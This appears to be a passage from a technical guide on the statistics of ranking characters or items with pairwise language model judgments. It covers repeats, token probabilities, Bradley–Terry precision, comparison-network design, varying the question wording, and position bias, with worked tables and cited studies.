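If every pair had the average flip rate of about 14%, three verdicts would give roughly 95% agreement. It actually takes 11 because a few pairs are nearly even, so the average is a poor basis for choosing m. For the closest pairs, even the 50-verdict majority is an uncertain reference, since it would often be wrong at p = 0.55.

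### When repeats add little

When a model gives the same answer almost every time, one match provides nearly all the information about a pair. At p = 0.98, the first match has a 98% chance of identifying the right leader, and repeating the prompt mostly confirms it.

*Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on repeated comparisons of replies to a personal dilemma. At temperature 0, 13 of the models gave the same verdict on every repeat, but six of those 13 gave consistent verdicts only half the time when the two replies swapped places. Repeating only the original prompt would not have revealed this inconsistency.

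Repeats also add less when the answers are not independent. If any two matches of a pair have a correlation of ρ, then m matches hold as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.2, 20 matches are worth about four, and no number of matches is worth more than five. Besides reused seeds and stored replies, such correlation can come from putting all the matches in one conversation, because the model can then see its earlier choices and may stick to them. Each match should start a fresh conversation.

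### Reading the probability instead of sampling

To turn the token probabilities of the two letters into a win probability, a researcher can adapt the formula that *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives for a yes-or-no verdict:

P(Holmes) = q(K) / (q(K) + q(T))

Here q(K) is the total probability of all the tokens that the script parses as "K", including versions with a leading space, and q(T) is the same for "T". Suppose the model gives "K" a probability of 0.42, "K" with a leading space 0.03, and "T" 0.30. The win probability for Holmes is then 0.45/0.75, or 60%. Estimating it by sampling would take 2,400 matches for a standard error of one percentage point.

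Some evidence suggests that these probabilities are worth keeping. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models compare pairs of texts with known human preferences. In 92 of 120 cases, a probability-weighted average of the possible verdicts was more accurate than the most likely verdict.

The method may miss an unlikely letter, because one commercial interface reports only the 20 most probable tokens, according to *Auditing the Judge*. The formula also ignores other tokens, perhaps the first word of a refusal, which hold the remaining probability of 0.25 in the Holmes example. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresented the written answers of models trained to follow instructions, and warned against using them especially where refusals are likely. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that when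 the two methods disagreed, written answers were more robust to changes in the prompt. Newer models may behave differently, so a researcher should sample perhaps 100 written replies for a few pairs and compare the shares with the calculated probabilities.

This shortcut fails when the model reasons in writing first, because the reasoning has usually settled the choice before the model writes the letter. The probability of "K" is then close to 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues measured this as the standard deviation of the verdict, which would be 0.5 for an even split between the two extremes. When GPT-4o ranked pairs from one benchmark, the standard deviation averaged 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) also found that reasoning concentrates a model's output probabilities.

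That near-certainty belongs to one piece of reasoning. The win probability is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

P(Holmes) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(K | reasoning)

If 60% of the possible reasoning texts lead firmly to Holmes, his win probability is 60%, even though each query shows a value near 0 or 1. Estimating his win probability therefore requires sampling the reasoning many times. Each sampled value adds little information beyond the answer letter, so the binomial table applies again.

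### An error rate from two matches per pair

Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, tried to measure how reliable such choices are with just two matches per pair, one in each presentation order. The method assumes that each pair has a true winner and that the model names the wrong one with probability ε, independently in each match. The two matches then have three possible outcomes:

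| Outcome | Probability | At ε = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | (1 − ε)² | 75.7% |
| One win each | 2ε(1 − ε) | 22.6% |
| Wrong both times | ε² | 1.7% |

Nobody knows the true winners, so Li estimated ε from the overall ranking. Each text scores 1 for every opponent it beats twice, 0 for a split and −1 for every opponent that beats it twice. Without errors, the scores of N texts would be evenly spaced from N − 1 down to 1 − N. Li simulated tables of results at many values of ε and chose the value whose deviations from even spacing best matched those in the real results as the number of texts grew.

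Six models compared 100 texts of each of five kinds at a temperature of 0.1. The fitted error rates were:

| Model | Slogans | Short poems | Academic abstracts | Meaningless paragraphs (two kinds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (4.1 mini) | 7.5% | 13% | 9% | 26.5%, 20.5% |
| Claude (3.5 Sonnet) | 6% | 4% | 6% | 42%, 32.5% |
| DeepSeek (V3) | 14% | 8.5% | 14.5% | 31%, 23% |
| Gemini (2.5 Flash) | 40% | 16.5% | 33.5% | 50%, 34% |
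| Grok (3 mini) | 4.5% | 4% | 7% | 23.5%, 33% |
| Qwen (2.5-72B) | 4.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 50%, 50% |

The rates are low for most meaningful texts and high for nonsense, as one would expect. Each of three changes to the prompt, such as translating it into Chinese, moved the fitted rates by more than a third of their original size on average.

But the fitted error rates are hard to interpret as literal chances of error. On short poems, ChatGPT's choice between two texts reversed in 39% of pairs when their order changed. Independent errors at the fitted rate of 13% would reverse only 22.6% of pairs, and reaching 39% would take an error rate of about 27%. Li also fitted separate error rates for the two orders, but for ChatGPT on poems these were 15.5% and 10%, still too low to account for the reversals. Gemini's verdicts on slogans reversed in 88% of pairs, although independent errors at a single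 rate could account for at most 50%. A likely explanation is that the models often chose by position in close pairs, where a reversal has little effect on the overall scores.

Li ran the ChatGPT comparison of poems three times, and the share of reversed pairs was 39.01%, 38.95% and 39.03%. If each of the 4,950 pairs had an independent 39% chance of reversing in every run, that share would typically vary by about 0.7 percentage points. The shares were much closer than that, which suggests that mostly the same pairs reversed each time, as expected at such a low temperature. Li says repeated answers may not be independent. For a ranking of characters, two matches per pair, one in each order, would take 380 queries and show how many of the 190 pairs depend on presentation order, but not the win probability of any one pair.

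## How matches per pair set the precision of the whole ordering

Holmes's and Ahab's matches against the other 18 characters also help estimate the gap between the two. If Holmes often beats Bennet and Ahab rarely does, Holmes is probably stronger than Ahab, even if they never play each other. A round robin therefore orders two characters much more precisely than their direct matches alone could.

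### Information from shared opponents

A win share p over m matches has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). A small change in the share changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, so dividing the standard error by p(1 − p) converts it to log-odds. For two equally strong characters p is 0.5, so their estimated log-odds gap has a standard error of 2/√m and a variance of 4/m.

We can also estimate the gap between Holmes and Ahab from their matches against Bennet, by adding the gap between Holmes and Bennet to the gap between Bennet and Ahab. If all three are equally strong, each of these two estimates has a variance of 4/m. They come from separate matches, so their errors are independent and their sum has a variance of 8/m. A shared opponent therefore provides half as much information as the direct matches, and with n characters, each pair has n − 2 shared opponents.

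The best way to combine independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. The inverse variance of the combined estimate is then the sum of the separate ones:

m/4 + (n − 2) × m/8 = mn/8

The standard error of a gap in a full round robin is therefore

SE = √(8 / (mn))

With n = 2 this becomes 2/√m, the result for two characters on their own. With 20 characters, a pair's direct matches supply only a tenth of the information about that pair. Longer routes, through two or more other characters, add nothing when everyone is equally strong, because the Bradley–Terry order in a round robin depends only on win totals, and a match between Bennet and a fourth character changes neither Holmes's total nor Ahab's.

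For characters of similar strength, the fitted gap is about 4/(mn) times the difference between their win totals, so its standard error can also be stated in wins. At m = 10, with each character playing 190 matches, one standard error is a difference of ten wins. If Holmes finishes with 100 wins and Ahab with 94, the difference is only 0.6 standard errors, too small to rank Holmes above Ahab with confidence.

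In *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, Chen, Gao and Zhang (2021) derive the same kind of pooling for a simpler model, in which each comparison gives the difference between two strengths plus normally distributed noise. The uncertainty of every gap can then be calculated exactly from which pairs were compared. For a full round robin, their formula gives a variance of 2/n times the noise variance, or 8/(mn) when the noise variance is 4/m.

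Each character plays m(n − 1) matches, and the standard error is roughly √(8 / (m(n − 1))). Doubling the number of characters to 40 while keeping m at 10 lowers the standard error from 0.20 to 0.14, but requires 7,800 queries instead of 1,900. Spreading the original 1,900 queries over 40 characters instead raises it to 0.29.

### Precision for 20 characters

The table applies the formula to the study of 20 characters. A swap occurs when the finished list ranks the weaker of two characters higher. Its probability is the area under a bell curve more than gap/SE standard errors below the mean.

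| m | Queries | Standard error of a gap | In Elo points | Swap at gap 0.1 | Swap at gap 0.2 | Swap at gap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 380 | 0.45 | 78 | 41% | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 1,900 | 0.20 | 35 | 31% | 16% | 0.6% |
| 27 | 5,130 | 0.12 | 21 | 21% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 50 | 9,500 | 0.09 | 16 | 13% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 78 | 14,820 | 0.07 | 12 | 8% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

A gap of 0.2 corresponds to a win probability of 55%. About 27 matches per pair give a 95% chance of ordering one such pair correctly, compared with 268 when the two characters' own matches are the only evidence. The saving is a factor of n/2, or ten. For other gaps and other numbers of characters, the requirement for one pair is

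m = 21.6 / (n × gap²)

where 21.6 is 8 × 1.645². A gap of 0.02 would take about 2,700 matches per pair, so some neighbours will stay unresolved at any realistic cost.

Getting the whole list right takes more matches per pair than getting one pair right. Suppose all 19 pairs of neighbours are 0.2 apart. At m = 27, each pair has a 5% chance of being swapped, so the average list contains about one swap. Limiting each pair's chance to 5%/19, or 0.26%, keeps the chance of any swap among neighbours at or below 5%. The gap must then be 2.79 standard errors, which takes about 78 matches per pair.

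### When strengths are far apart

The figure of 78 is too low because it assumes both that the characters have similar strengths and that they are spaced 0.2 log-odds apart. With that spacing, 20 characters span 3.8 units of log-odds, and the first would beat the last 98% of the time.

Lopsided matches provide little information about strength. A model that picks Bennet over a minor villain 99% of the time would pick her almost as often if she were slightly weaker. The information in one match is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one character wins, and it equals 0.25 for an even match. It falls to 79% of that value at a strength gap of 1, 42% at a gap of 2 and 7% at a gap of 4. Chen and colleagues show that the information shrinks at least as fast as exp(−gap) for large gaps.

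Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, give an approximation that handles unequal strengths. In a full round robin, the error in character i's fitted strength is about

Σ (observed win share against j − p_ij) / Σ p_ij(1 − p_ij)

where both sums run over all the opponents j. The top of the fraction is luck, added up over opponents, and the bottom is the information in one round of matches. The variance of the error works out at 1/m divided by that information. With 20 equal characters the bottom is 4.75. When they are spaced 0.2 apart, it is 3.56 for a character in the middle and only 2.28 for the one at the top, who has no near-equals above her.

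Recalculating the gaps with these values raises the standard error at m = 10 from 0.20 to about 0.23 in the middle of the list and 0.28 at either end. About four of the 19 neighbouring pairs would then be in the wrong order. Ordering one neighbouring pair correctly with 95% probability takes about 36 matches per pair in the middle and 51 at the ends. Ordering all 19 correctly takes about 120 matches per pair, or 22,800 queries in total.

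These calculations assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the matches are independent. Correlated answers limit how far more matches can reduce the standard error. If any two matches of the same pair have a correlation of 0.2, each pair gives at most as much information as five independent matches, however many are run, so the standard error for 20 characters can't fall below 0.28.

The bell curve is also an approximation. Simons and Yao proved in 1999 that it describes the errors in a full round robin as the number of characters grows. Gao and colleagues extended this large-cast result to designs where most pairs never meet, assuming that the range of strengths stays bounded. For a fixed cast of 20, standard large-sample theory leads to the same formula once every character has played many matches. The figures for m = 2 are rougher than the rest because each character plays only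 38 matches.

### Which pairs should meet

A study that skips some pairs must still connect all its characters through chains of matches. Suppose the ten literary figures among the 20 play only one another, and so do the ten AI personas. Adding 5 to the strength of every persona would not change the model's predictions for the matches played, so the researcher cannot tell from the data whether Bennet ranks above or below any of them. In *Spectral MLE*, Chen and Suh (2015) trace this requirement to L. R. Ford's 1957 work, and Ameli and colleagues list a connected network of comparisons among the assumptions of their chatbot rankings. A fitting program may print a combined ranking even when the network is not connected, so the researcher has to check.

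A researcher can link 20 characters with 19 pairs by planning which pairs to include. If each pair instead enters the study at random with probability q, the pairs are likely to link all n characters only when q exceeds (ln n)/n. For 20 characters that threshold is 0.15, or about 28 of the 190 pairs, and a safe design would include well over 28.

The links must connect all the characters, and their arrangement also affects precision. The table below compares six designs that each use about 1,900 queries on 20 equally strong characters.

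| Design | Pairs that meet | Matches per pair | Standard error, best gap | Standard error, worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full round robin | 190 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Two groups of ten, each character meeting the whole other group | 100 | 19 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Star: one character meets all the others | 19 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Ring | 20 | 95 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Two round robins of ten, joined by one pair | 91 | 21 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
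| Chain | 19 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.87 |

In a chain, the first and last characters are connected only through 19 links, whose variances add up. The two joined round robins give precise comparisons within each group, but every comparison between the groups depends on the 21 matches of a single pair. Random pairs rarely produce such bottlenecks. By a rough calculation, if each character meets five others drawn at random, the standard error averages about 0.22.

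Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that these differences grow with the size of the cast. For n characters and N total queries, the worst-case squared error in strength, summed over all characters, grows as n²/N for a round robin or a star. It grows at least as fast as n³/N for a chain, a ring or two joined groups. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry or a similar model, and a limit on how far apart the strengths can be. Without that limit, the worst-case error is infinite.

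They also find the n²/N rate for expanders, which are sparse networks without bottlenecks, and prefer these to a round robin when queries are scarce. A star, in which every match includes the same central character, reaches the same rate but seems risky for ranking characters. If the model strongly likes or dislikes the central character, every match in the study is lopsided.

If the network of matched pairs has no bottlenecks, a match between a new pair improves the ordering about as much as a repeat of an old one. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) proves an upper limit on the error that is proportional to √(log n / (kd)), where n is the number of characters, d is the average number of opponents per character and k is the number of matches against each opponent. For a given n, the limit depends only on the product kd, as long as each character has enough opponents. In the paper's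 simulations with 400 items, the error fell in proportion to 1/√k as k increased and to 1/√d as d increased.

Matching new pairs is a better use of matches than repeating existing ones when the new pairs shorten a long chain of comparisons between characters, or when the existing pairs are lopsided. New pairs also reduce the effect of a model's odd reaction to one matchup, which matters less when a character has 19 opponents than when it has three. Repeats are better for estimating the win probability of one particular pair.

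With 20 characters, one match for every pair takes only 190 queries, so there is little reason to leave any pair out. With 500 characters, there are 124,750 pairs, but matching each character against 20 random opponents would require only 5,000 pairs.

### Undefeated characters

Even in a well-linked network, a character that wins every match has no finite strength estimate. Suppose Bennet wins all 190 of her matches at m = 10, and her opponents are equally strong. If her strength were 3 units above theirs, the chance of that record would be about 0.01%. At 5 units it would be 28%, and at 8 units 94%. The chance keeps rising with her strength, so any number a program reports for her depends on where it stopped searching.

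The same failure occurs when a group of characters never loses to anyone outside it. The strengths are all finite only if, for every way of splitting the cast into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

More matches per pair usually solve the problem by making an undefeated record less likely. A character with a 95% chance of winning each match has a 14% chance of finishing undefeated at m = 2, but only a 0.006% chance at m = 10. With a 98% chance of winning each match, those figures are 46% and 2%.

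When the problem remains, the researcher can remove the character from the fit. Negahban and colleagues, like earlier researchers, dropped four of the 87 drivers from the 2002 NASCAR results because they had finished last in every race they entered. The researcher can place an undefeated character at the top of the list without estimating her strength, but her distance from second place is then unknown.

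Adding imaginary results keeps everyone in the fit. Negahban and colleagues describe a version for their own ranking method that adds ε wins for each side to every pair, and suggest ε = 1 when there is no better information. The same adjustment works for Bradley–Terry. It has a large effect on undefeated characters, as these fitted leads over equally strong opponents show:

| Record against each opponent | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
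|---|---|---|
| 2–0 | 1.10 | 3.04 |
| 10–0 | 2.40 | 4.62 |

The size of an undefeated character's lead therefore depends heavily on a number the researcher chose. At m = 2 and ε = 1, the study has as many imaginary matches as real ones, which pulls all 20 strengths towards the average. A third remedy, the ridge penalty, subtracts a multiple of the squared strengths from the quantity the program maximises, and the researcher also chooses that multiple. In a full round robin, neither adjustment changes the order, which still follows the win totals.

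Daynauth and colleagues attribute Bradley–Terry's weaker predictions partly to lopsided records, such as GPT-4 Turbo's 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. Bradley–Terry predicted GPT-4 Turbo's matches with an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.95 for Elo. They attribute the gap to a known bias in models like Bradley–Terry when one outcome is rare. That bias shrinks as matches accumulate, and it is probably too small to matter after 16,000 of them. A scale that fits some matchups badly seems a likelier cause.

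### How many comparisons the theorems require

The calculations above give the number of matches needed for one cast. Mathematicians have also proved how the number needed grows with the size of the cast, for any ranking method.

Chen and Suh study the top k, where the aim is to find the right k characters without ordering them. The difficulty depends on how far apart the k-th and (k + 1)-th characters are. If a share q of all pairs meet, the number of matches per pair must be at least a constant times

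log n / (n × q × Δ²)

Here Δ is the difference between exp(strength) for those two characters, divided by the largest exp(strength) in the cast. The paper gives a method that succeeds with this many matches, up to a constant factor, and proves that no method can succeed in every case with fewer. The proof assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a bounded range of strengths, and pairs drawn at random before any results are known.

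Apart from the logarithm, this has the same form as the rule for a single pair: both have the number of characters and the square of a gap in the denominator. The logarithm comes from having to avoid a mistake anywhere near the cut-off. In the cast with neighbours 0.2 apart, about 40 matches per pair would get the top five right 95% of the time, a third of the number needed for the full order.

Recovering the full order requires every pair of neighbours to be far enough apart. Chen and Suh note that the gaps must all fit into a fixed range, so with n characters the smallest gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Substituting that into their formula gives on the order of n log n matches per pair in a full round robin. Even ordering a single neighbouring pair becomes harder as the cast grows. If the researcher doubles the study from 20 to 40 characters drawn from the same range of strengths,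 the gap between neighbours halves from 0.2 to 0.1, and the simple formula gives 54 matches per pair instead of 27. With 780 pairs, the total rises from 5,130 queries to about 42,000.

A less demanding standard allows a few mistakes in the list, which Chen and colleagues measure as the number of wrongly ordered pairs per character. They assume the Bradley–Terry model and roughly even gaps between neighbours. In a full round robin, the number of errors then depends on m, the number of matches per pair, multiplied by the gap. While that product is below about 1, errors fall slowly, in proportion to 1/√(m × gap) at best. Above 1, they fall exponentially. For neighbours 0.2 apart, the exponential fall begins at around five matches per pair, although the theorem does not specify the constants.

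That product doesn't depend on the number of characters, because almost all the information about a character's position comes from matches against others that are about equally preferred. The number of those near-equals is proportional to 1/gap, however long the list is.

Their result for normally distributed noise does include a constant. It implies that a large cast can be ordered without error once n × gap² exceeds 4 ln n times the noise variance. Setting that variance to 4/m, as for even matches, gives about 60 matches per pair for 20 characters with gaps of 0.2. With 60 matches per pair, the calculation behind the figure of 78 gives at least an 86% chance of a perfect order, so the two agree reasonably well.

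Most of these theorems are poor guides to the actual number of matches needed. The guarantee that Negahban and colleagues prove for random pairs is meaningful only if each of the 20 characters has more than 19 opponents, which is impossible because each has only 19 others to face. The theorems are more useful for showing what happens when a study grows.

### Ranking without a single scale

Language models' choices do not always fit the single scale that Bradley–Terry assumes. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, do without that assumption. They define the correct order by each character's chance of beating a random opponent from the cast, and rank characters by counting wins. Their proof allows any set of win probabilities, including ones that form cycles, and assumes only that the matches are independent.

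In a full round robin of n characters with m matches per pair, counting wins finds the right top k with an error probability of at most 1/n² if the average win rates on either side of the cut-off differ by at least 4 × √(log n / (nm)). If the difference is smaller than a seventh of √(log n / (nm)), every method fails at least one time in seven in the worst case. For 20 characters and a difference of five percentage points, 960 matches per pair are therefore enough for this guarantee, and one match is too few in the worst case. The required difference shrinks at the same rate as under Bradley–Terry, so a round robin can give a repeatable order even if the characters don't fit a perfect scale.

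Shah and Wainwright also compared counting with Chen and Suh's method in simulations with 500 items. Both methods found the top 125 when the data followed Bradley–Terry. When one item broke the pattern by always beating the best quarter of the others and losing to the rest, counting still succeeded but Chen and Suh's method failed. Every pair in the simulation met equally often, and in that case an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives the same order as counting. The failure therefore comes from Chen and Suh's particular procedure and is weak evidence against Bradley–Terry itself.

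Counting wins is less reliable when many pairs never meet. In simulations by Negahban and colleagues, each item met a limited number of random opponents, and the error from counting wins never fell to zero, however many times they repeated the matches. Bradley–Terry avoids this by correcting for easy opponents, but the correction works only if the scale is right.

*Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* makes this dependence precise.

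That 2017 paper shows that under Bradley–Terry and similar models, a connected network is enough to recover the strengths, given unlimited matches. Under weaker assumptions, a connected network is not enough if a large share of the characters never meet one another.

If the stronger character in every pair wins 75% of the time, however far apart they are, the design with two groups of ten cannot order two characters who are neighbours in the true order and belong to the same group, no matter how many matches are run. They never meet each other, and they have identical chances against everyone they do meet.

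A full round robin can order the two neighbours, but pooling all their results means it needs more matches to do so. The two differ only in their direct matches, so results against the other 18 characters add noise to their win totals. By calculation, the totals put them in the right order 95% of the time at about 81 matches per pair, while the direct matches alone would need only about eight. When two neighbours in a finished list have a lopsided direct record, the researcher should therefore compare that record with the fitted gap before trusting either.

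## Dividing matches among wordings, presentation orders and repeats

A ranking can come out the same in every rerun and still depend on how the question is worded. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between numbers under 50 wordings of one question. With the wording "Regarding these two numbers, which one would you put first?", the best-fitting ranking contradicted only 0.2% of the choices, because the choices mostly followed numerical order. With "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?", the best-fitting ranking contradicted a third of them. A researcher who used only the "put first" wording would get almost the same ranking every time, and might mistake numerical order for a preference.

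More repeats of one wording can't reveal such a mistake, so a researcher with a fixed number of matches per pair has to decide how many wordings to use and how often to repeat each.

### Wordings and repeats

Suppose the researcher writes T wordings and runs each of them r times on Holmes and Ahab, so that m = T × r. Holmes's win probability p varies from wording to wording with a standard deviation of σ_w. If the T wordings resemble a random sample of the reasonable ones, the variance of Holmes's overall win share is

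σ_w² / T + (average of p(1 − p)) / (T × r)

The part before the plus sign comes from the choice of wordings, and the rest comes from the sampling of answers. More repeats reduce only the sampling part.

In an example with 100 matches, the win probability p averages 0.6 across wordings, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The average of p(1 − p) is then 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.15², or 0.2175.

| Wordings | Repeats of each | Standard error of Holmes's win share | Chance that Ahab finishes ahead |
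|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.157 | 26% |
| 4 | 25 | 0.088 | 13% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.057 | 4% |
| 50 | 2 | 0.051 | 3% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.049 | 2% |

With one wording, the standard error can't fall below 0.15, however many repeats the researcher runs. About a quarter of the wordings favour Ahab, and a study that uses just one of these wordings will put him ahead more reliably as it adds matches. In the earlier formula for correlated answers, two matches with the same wording have a correlation of 0.0225/0.24, or about 0.09, so a hundred of them give about as much information as ten independent matches.

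For a fixed number of matches, one match per wording always gives the smallest standard error. Most of the gain comes from the first 20 wordings, because by then sampling contributes more to the error than differences between wordings do. Each new wording takes some work to write and check, but it can be used for all 190 pairs.

The choice matters even more in a full ranking. Results against shared opponents reduce the sampling error of a gap, but they may not reduce the effect of a wording. "Which of these two would you champion?" might favour heroes against everyone, for example, and then a hero's matches against all 19 opponents contain the same distortion. A standard deviation of 0.15 in win probability is about 0.6 in log-odds. If wordings shift the gap between Holmes and Ahab by that much, and the 20 characters are about equally strong, the standard error of the gap is roughly

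√(0.6² / T + 8 / (mn))

| Wordings | Matches per pair | Queries | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,900 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 100 | 19,000 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,900 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 100 | 19,000 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 100 | 19,000 | 0.11 |

Making ten times as many queries under one wording barely reduces the error, while splitting the original number of queries among ten wordings cuts it by more than half. This is a pessimistic case, because a wording's effects partly cancel across opponents if it affects only particular matchups.

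Real data can have the same kind of floor. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested whether models favour their own text. It reanalysed 21,828 choices in which five models picked between a human's description of a product, research paper or film and one written by one of the five models. The share of wins for each combination of writer and chooser varied by more than the sampling of answers could explain. With five models and 200 matches per combination, such a study would have a 66% chance of detecting a bias of five percentage points. Using 3,000 matches per combination would raise that chance to 85%, but would require 75,000 matches in total. Adding three models and keeping 200 matches per combination would raise it to 86% with a total of 12,800.

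### An experiment with fifty wordings

Blumer and colleagues used three sets of items: 200 numbers below 1,000, 200 common American first names, and 199 names of fictional cities. They arranged each set in a random ring and matched every item with its two neighbours, so a ring of 200 items gave 200 pairs. They ran each pair once in each presentation order under each of 50 wordings, which makes 200 × 2 × 50 = 20,000 matches for a ring of that size. To produce the wordings, they had a language model write ten paraphrases of "Which of these two names do you prefer?" at a time until they had 50.

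This design would rank the 200 items poorly, because the estimated gap between two items on opposite sides of the ring would have a standard error of about 1.4 log-odds even if all the items were equally strong. But Blumer and colleagues wanted to know which features help an item win, and a ring is good enough for that. In all five models, for instance, the name more common among babies born in 2020 won between 65% and 75% of matches.

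They fitted a mixed-effects model to separate the effect of wording from noise. This regression divides the variation in win rates into differences between wordings, differences between pairs, and a remainder.

| Model | Set | Wording | Pair | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Names | 4.8% | 3.2% | 92.0% |
| | Numbers | 10.2% | 4.4% | 85.4% |
| | Cities | 3.0% | 5.6% | 91.4% |
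| Gemini 3 Flash | Names | 5.0% | 16.4% | 78.6% |
| | Numbers | 3.6% | 13.4% | 83.0% |
| | Cities | 1.3% | 27.7% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Names | 6.7% | 42.2% | 51.1% |
| | Numbers | 19.5% | 9.9% | 70.5% |
| | Cities | 16.2% | 17.0% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Names | 9.5% | 9.5% | 81.0% |
| | Numbers | 8.6% | 4.1% | 87.3% |
| | Cities | 7.1% | 11.0% | 81.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | Names | 7.2% | 9.3% | 83.5% |
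| | Numbers | 4.5% | 4.6% | 90.9% |

In 12 of these 14 cases, results differed between wordings by more than sampling noise would explain at the 5% level. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash on names and on numbers. The differences between wordings correspond to standard deviations of roughly 3 to 10 percentage points.

These figures probably understate σ_w for a single pair. A wording can affect one matchup in particular, and because the model answered each combination only once, the regression can't tell such an effect from sampling noise. Both end up in the remainder. Separating them takes at least two repeats of each wording, which a researcher can run on a few pairs as a pilot. The estimate for one pair is

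σ_w² ≈ (variance of the T win shares) − (average of share × (1 − share)) / (r − 1)

With 20 wordings and ten repeats of each, the wordings' win shares in the Holmes and Ahab example would have a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with about 15 if wording made no difference. Estimates from single pairs are rough, so it is better to average them over all the pairs in the pilot.

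The question "Which one would you put first?" made Gemini 2.5 Flash choose names in alphabetical order, which is easy to explain. "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" was also an outlier, but the reason is less clear. Commands of this kind tended to favour the option shown first, and questions with an inserted clause may have favoured the second. A wording that favoured the first-shown option among names usually did so among cities too, so a pilot on other material can reveal some troublesome wordings in advance.

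In an earlier version of the experiment, where every pair met, Blumer and colleagues also combined the 50 wordings by majority vote. For names, the best single list contradicted 7% of the majorities, compared with 10% to 28% of the choices under individual wordings, excluding one wording that mostly produced alphabetical order. Part of this improvement must come from having 50 votes instead of one. For numbers, the best list contradicted 17% of the majorities, compared with only 0.2% of the choices under the wording "put first". Consistency is therefore a bad reason to prefer one wording to another. Researchers should decide which wordings express the intended question before seeing any results, and then keep all of those wordings.

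### Why every pair needs both presentation orders

If Holmes always appears first, a preference for Holmes and a preference for the first position produce the same data. The order effect varies greatly in strength, as illustrated by Blumer and colleagues' figures for how often the first-shown item wins.

| Model | Names | Numbers | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 59% | 51% |
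| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 50% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 63% | 51% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 51% | 48% | 39% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 57% | 57% | not tested |

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first of two names 82% of the time, and lowering the temperature to 0.1 didn't change that rate. It did not strongly favour the first of two cities. GPT-5 Mini showed no order preference with names but favoured the second of two cities. Because order bias varies with what is being compared, a researcher can't reuse a correction for it from another study of the same model.

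Presentation order can change the winner of individual matches even when each position wins about 50% of the time on average. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that, in two studies of paired statements, swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% and 8.5% of cases, while repeating an identical request changed it in only 1.4%. In one study the model favoured the second statement by about 3.6 percentage points. In the other it had almost no overall lean, because the reversals went in both directions. The effect on the ranking was small, and the scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.982.

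*DIAL* (2026) adds the order effect to the Bradley–Terry model as a separate number b:

P(i beats j when i is shown first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j + b)))

A positive b favours the first position. If b is the same for all pairs, matching even one pair in both orders is enough in principle to distinguish b from the strengths. Some designs that use only one order per pair can also do this, but others cannot. For example, if ten literary figures play only against ten AI personas and always appear first, an order effect is indistinguishable from a general preference for literary figures.

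### What balancing leaves behind

Splitting matches equally between the two orders also pulls the win shares towards 50%. If a model always picks the character shown first, each character in a pair wins half the matches, and no number of matches will produce a ranking.

The table shows what happens with weaker order effects. Holmes leads Ahab by 0.5, and each presentation order gets half of the matches.

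| How often the model picks the first of two equal characters | Holmes's win share | Matches needed, relative to no order effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 1 |
| 60% | 62% | 1.04 |
| 80% | 58% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 55% | 2.8 |
| 98% | 51% | 13 |

The last column is 1/(4q(1 − q)), where q is the figure in the first column, and applies to characters of similar strength. Fitting b corrects the size of the gap but can't recover the lost information, because a choice determined almost entirely by position reveals little about the characters. At Claude Haiku 4.5's 82% for names, a researcher would need about 1.7 times as many matches.

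The formula with b also explains why order matters most in close pairs. If q is 80%, a character wins 80% of its matches against an equal when it comes first and 20% when it comes second. A character that leads by 3 wins 99% when it comes first and 83% when it comes second. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes the same pattern in models that judge the quality of texts.

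Balancing keeps the characters in the right order if b is the same for every pair, but the ranking can change if b varies. Żatuchin found that when Llama 3.1 70B chose between product descriptions, order decided 72% of the cases in which the model-written description was its own, and 26% of the others. Although every pair appeared in both orders, Llama's own descriptions were chosen about 20 percentage points less often than other models' descriptions. Among the cases that order didn't decide, they were chosen 2 points more often. Similarly, in a ranking of characters, a strong character that often triggers the order effect would fall, and a weak one that often triggers it would rise.

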